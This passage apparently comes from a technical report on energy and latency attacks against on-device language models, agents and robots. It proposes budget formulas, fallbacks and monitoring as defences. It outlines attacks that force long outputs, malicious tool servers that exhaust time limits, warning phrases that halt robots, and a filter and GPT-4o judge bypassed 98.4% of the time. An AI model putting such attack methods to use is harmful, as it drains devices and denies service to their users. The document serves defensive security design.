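| Hard limit | Software outside the model stops it after 500 tokens | Never more than 500 tokens |

Asking a model for short answers can work well on ordinary inputs. Concise CoT shortened answers by roughly 48%, with negligible loss of accuracy on non-mathematical tasks. But an attacker's text can contain a request for long ones, and the robot model described earlier wrote 714 tokens despite an instruction to answer in one sentence.

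Training a model to keep its output short is harder for an attacker to override than a prompt instruction, because the preference is in the model's weights. CoT-Valve cut the average length of reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%. Nobody has shown that such training prevents a crafted puzzle from producing thousands of tokens.

Statistical rules adapt to each problem, so they can allow more reasoning where it helps. Their guarantees usually depend on future inputs resembling those used to set the rule, but an attacker can choose inputs that don't. AgentStop has a similar weakness, since it predicts failure from earlier runs.

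A hard limit on computation, energy or time applies regardless of the model's input or training, so it also stops a model that an attacker has tampered with to make it keep generating text.

However, a limit on output length does not set a deadline. *Prompt API hanging, never returning* (Camden, 2026) describes a web page that asked Chrome's built-in model to rate product reviews between 0 and 1. The page had worked before, but now it hung on the first review, and after a long time it failed with an error that the response had exceeded the output limit. No attacker was involved, and the cause is unclear. The limit eventually stopped the model, but it was far too high for an answer that needed only a few characters.

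A step limit caps the number of times an agent runs its model, but not how long each run takes. A time limit caps how long the user waits, but a computation that draws more power can still use more energy in the same time. A limit in joules protects the battery directly, but the software needs a trustworthy power reading to enforce it. Apple doesn't give iPhone apps such a reading, so they would have to estimate energy use from the number of tokens or the running time.

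### A token limit from a deadline

Suppose a result is due after *D* seconds, and everything except the language model takes *T*<sub>other</sub>. The prompt has at most *P* tokens, which the model reads at *v*<sub>read</sub> tokens per second, and it writes at *v*<sub>write</sub>. The token limit is then

$$G = \left\lfloor \left(D - T_{\text{other}} - \frac{P}{v_{\text{read}}}\right) v_{\text{write}} \right\rfloor$$

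where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, a delivery robot has 12 seconds to choose a way around a blocked pavement. Taking the picture and passing on the decision need 1 second, and the prompt has at most 600 tokens. When the robot's computer is cool, it reads 200 tokens per second and writes 10. Reading takes 3 seconds, which leaves 8 seconds for writing, or 80 tokens.

On a hot day, the computer slows to reading 150 tokens per second and writing 7. Reading takes 4 seconds, which leaves 7 seconds, enough to write 49 tokens. With a limit of 80 written tokens, the decision could take 16.4 seconds and arrive more than 4 seconds late. The designer should therefore base the limit on the slowest speeds the device can reach and set it at 49 tokens.

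The prompt's length needs a limit too, because a sign or web page that adds 600 tokens would delay the model's first output by another 4 seconds. The model might also run slower than the slowest speed observed, so the robot needs a timeout as well.

### A step limit from a battery allowance

A similar calculation protects a battery. If the owner allows the agent a share *a* of a battery that holds *C* joules, and each step can draw up to *p* extra watts for up to *t*<sub>max</sub> seconds, the daily limit is

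$$S = \left\lfloor \frac{aC}{p\,t_{\max}} \right\rfloor$$

A 15 watt-hour phone battery holds 54,000 joules. If the agent may use 10% of that per day, it has 5,400 joules. Suppose running the model draws at most 4 extra watts and the software stops any step after 30 seconds. A step then uses at most 120 joules, so the agent can take 45 steps a day.

This limit protects the battery but can stop the agent too early. If an ordinary step lasts 10 seconds, 45 of them use only 1,800 joules, and the agent stops with two-thirds of its energy allowance left. The phone could instead limit the model's total running time to 5,400 ÷ 4 = 1,350 seconds, or 22.5 minutes. That protects the battery equally well and allows 135 ordinary steps or 45 of the longest ones.

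### One budget for the whole task

An agent can obey every local limit and still overrun. Suppose its owner needs an answer within 60 seconds and the developer has set these limits:

- 100 tokens per reply, which take 10 seconds to write
- 5 seconds per tool call
- one retry after a failed call
- ten steps per task

An ordinary task has four steps, each with 3 seconds of writing and 1 second for the tool, so it takes 16 seconds. A malicious tool server can make the model write the full 100 tokens at every step and let both calls time out. Each step then takes 20 seconds and the task takes 200, although the agent has broken none of its limits. (The example leaves out the time for reading the prompt, which would make the overrun worse.)

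A single budget for the task prevents this. Before each action, the software subtracts what the task has already used and keeps a reserve for the ending. The action may take

$$\min(L,\; B - U - R)$$

where *L* is the action's own limit, *B* is the task's budget, *U* is the amount used so far and *R* is the reserve. With a budget of 60 seconds and a reserve of 10, the first two steps under attack use 40 seconds. Only 10 seconds remain before the reserve, and the third reply uses them all. The agent then has its last 10 seconds to tell the owner what it has found and that it didn't finish.

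Every retry, new session and helper agent has to draw on the same budget. If the agent passes work to three helpers and each gets its own 60 seconds, an attacker can use up to 180 more seconds of computation. A daily battery allowance should likewise cover all the day's tasks together.

In camera pipelines, too, a limit on one stage can leave earlier stages unrestricted. Gu and colleagues report a test of TrackShield with a tracker that also compares objects' appearance. TrackShield's limits on matching held, but the appearance comparison ran before those limits applied and took about 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

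### Timeouts and fallbacks

A timeout on the main model must leave enough time for the backup model to run. If a robot arm needs a command every 100 milliseconds, stopping the main model can take 10 milliseconds and running the simpler backup takes 15, the timeout can be at most 75 milliseconds. If the main model normally takes 60 milliseconds, it has 15 to spare.

The software must also be able to interrupt the slow step. The detection software from Ultralytics, which maintains several YOLO models, has a time limit for non-maximum suppression (NMS). When time runs out, it skips the remaining images in the batch. That doesn't help a robot that processes one image at a time, because its batch contains no other images.

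The right fallback depends on what the device is doing:

- **A simpler model** keeps the device working with less accurate results. It should take a fixed amount of time, or the attacker can slow it as well. The device may need to move more slowly while it relies on this model.
- **The last safe action** stays safe only briefly, so something independent of the slow model, such as a bumper or distance sensor, should be able to override the old command.
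- **A controlled stop** suits many ground robots, but a drone that hovers still uses its motors. If an attack keeps it waiting in the air, the fallback drains the battery much faster than the extra computation does, so the drone also needs a rule for when to land.

An attacker may want to trigger the fallback, as with the malicious sign that halts every passing delivery robot. Gu and colleagues describe *Semantic-DoS*, an attack that plays a robot short phrases that sound like safety warnings. It made robots stop in up to 98.3% of tests. The attack doesn't increase computation, but it shows that a protective stop can be a target. They also warn that an attacker can deny service by repeatedly triggering a safety checker that declines to answer when unsure.

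An attacker could also exploit a simpler backup model by slowing the main model until the device switches to the backup, then showing the device a picture that only the main model would classify correctly. A fallback that sends data to the cloud, as in the smart-home test, can expose private information.

Designers can make timeouts that trigger fallback mode less useful to attackers by restricting what the device does in that mode and by alerting a person when timeouts recur. Requiring several timely results before the device returns to normal also stops it from switching back and forth, though it prolongs the interruption.

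### What limits cost legitimate users

A low limit on response length can cut off good answers. Apple advises developers to ask for brevity first and to set a strict limit only to guard against unexpectedly long or runaway output. It gives "A cat is a small." as an example of what a strict limit can produce. A program that needs a complete calendar entry may fail when the output is cut off like this and retry the request. The retry runs the model again, which is another reason to count retries against the task's budget.

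Token limits mostly harm users with hard requests. Qwen3-32B used an average of 12,662 tokens on competition problems and 1,394 on simple questions. A limit of 4,000 tokens would not affect most simple questions, but it would cut off the answer to an average competition problem. Liu and colleagues say that such low limits are often impractical for reasoning models and that providers frequently allow 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. A phone assistant that only looks up opening hours can work with a much lower limit.

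A limit on detections can make a camera system discard real objects. The limit of 10 in the EVADE tests matched the largest number of objects in any test photograph, so a system using it would miss people on a crowded street. TrackShield's response to unusual load can also be too strict. Its most aggressive setting reduced tracking accuracy on ordinary video from 57.19 to 14.70.

Usage limits can block legitimate work when the system misidentifies its origin. In *Rate limit from SensitiveContentAnalysisML never lifts when using PCC*, Enderlyn describes an app for Apple devices that kept hitting a rate limit until its developer moved the analysis to a separate window. Someone who replied guessed that the operating system had treated the work as a background task.

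### Setting a limit from ordinary use

A developer can start by recording how many tokens, steps or detections each kind of task ordinarily needs. TrackShield sets its caps on matching at the 99th percentile of ordinary counts, the value that only 1% of them exceed. The recordings must not include attacks, because attacks would raise the limit.

If each step's limit is set at the 99th percentile, a step has a 1% chance of hitting it, and about 9.6% of tasks with ten independent steps will hit a limit at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>). At the same rate per frame, a camera that processes 30 frames per second would exceed its limit every 3.3 seconds on average. In practice, the frames that exceed it would cluster in crowded scenes, where losing an object may matter most.

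The developer then compares this figure with the maximum the device can support. The delivery robot's deadline allows 49 tokens. If 99% of its ordinary decisions fit in 35 tokens, any limit from 35 to 49 meets both requirements. Within that range, a lower limit saves more energy under attack but cuts off more decisions. If ordinary decisions need up to 120 tokens, no limit will work, and the robot needs a faster model, a shorter answer format or more time to decide.

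### What phone platforms enforce

Android and iOS already limit how apps use the phone's built-in language model. The table brings together the limits mentioned earlier and adds how Apple handles simultaneous requests:

| Limit | Gemini Nano on Android | Apple's on-device model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent requests | "Busy" error once the app exceeds its quota | Delay when too many requests run at once |
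| Long-term use | Error for exceeding a battery quota, such as a daily one | No daily quota described |
| Background use | Refused | May be slowed or cancelled |
| Tokens per session | Not given in the overview | 4,096 for input and output together |

Google recommends that an app wait longer after each "busy" error before retrying. Its background rule also covers foreground services, a type of Android task that can continue after the user leaves the app. The documentation doesn't give the size of the quotas, so a developer can't use it to calculate how much battery an attack could use.

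An Apple engineer explains in *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* that when too many requests run at once, an app may be delayed without getting an error. A slow answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the input is malicious. Developers also have trouble predicting the limits. In *Rate limit exceeded when using Foundation Model framework*, one developer reports that a request for a long story almost always failed after about 17 seconds, but an Apple employee couldn't reproduce the problem.

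In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the speaker said, without giving measurements, that using a local model for short tasks 10 to 20 times a day is no concern for battery life, but that continuous use can drain the battery quickly. An attacker could craft an input that turns one of those short tasks into a long one.

These platform limits mainly stop one app from monopolising the model or the battery. They don't set deadlines for tasks, so an agent's developer still has to do that.

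### Watching the hardware

A device could also look for attacks by monitoring its chip's power use, temperature and activity. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, 2026) proposes a separate security layer attached to the AI chip. The layer would read the chip's sensors directly and keep working even if an attacker controlled the operating system.

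Their experiment ran six workloads without such a layer on an Nvidia L40S, a 350-watt chip in a computing cluster. They read the chip's sensors ten times per second through Nvidia's ordinary monitoring software. The workloads were idling, training, inference, a stand-in for cryptocurrency mining, bulk copying of data out of the chip's memory, and Rowhammer.

Training drew 349 watts and Rowhammer 237, although the software reported the chip as fully busy for both. The mining stand-in drew 87 watts while the software reported no activity. Benda and colleagues conclude that combining several readings separates all six workloads, but they report no error rates for a working detector.

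None of the workloads was an energy-latency attack on a model. Such an attack would probably be much harder to recognise, because the chip runs the same model in the same way, only for longer. A language model that writes 2,000 tokens should leave nearly the same trace each second as one that writes 200. To raise an alarm, the monitor would need an expected duration for the task, which the device could simply enforce as a limit.

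Hardware monitoring looks more promising against tampering. If an attacker used Rowhammer to alter a model's weights, the monitor might detect the memory accesses before the altered model ran. Benda's team acknowledges that basic hardware monitoring may miss stealthy attacks, and leaves the more advanced checks it proposes for later work.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once attackers design new ones around it. Researchers have rarely tested for this:

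| Defence | Did the attacker adapt to it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve image-cleaning settings before offloading | Yes | At least 99.8% of attacked pictures still went to the cloud |
| Limits on offloading per account | Partly, by using ten accounts each | Limits per account failed; a cap on all anonymous requests worked |
| Text filter and GPT-4o judge | Partly, by writing natural text | 98.4% of attacks got through |
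| PDM-Pure, which regenerates images to remove alterations | No | Detections fell from between 152 and 300 to the ordinary 5 |
| TrackShield | No | Tracking stayed fast |

Gu and colleagues describe a test of the purifier PDM-Pure that counted detections by the detector YOLOv8n but didn't measure time. The purifier also needs computation, which a small device may not be able to spare. Pruning, which removes parts of a network, can reduce the effect of sponge poisoning, but neither it nor the methods that shorten a model's reasoning have been tested against an adaptive attacker.

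Hard limits need a different test, because an attacker who knows that a reply can have at most 500 tokens can aim for nearly that many at every step. The developer can measure the resulting energy use and delay without inventing an attack, by replacing the model with a program that always writes the maximum number of tokens and each tool with one that responds just before its timeout. If the device still meets its deadline and stays within its battery allowance, those limits are low enough. The same test can reveal a retry or helper agent that the developer didn't count toward the budget.
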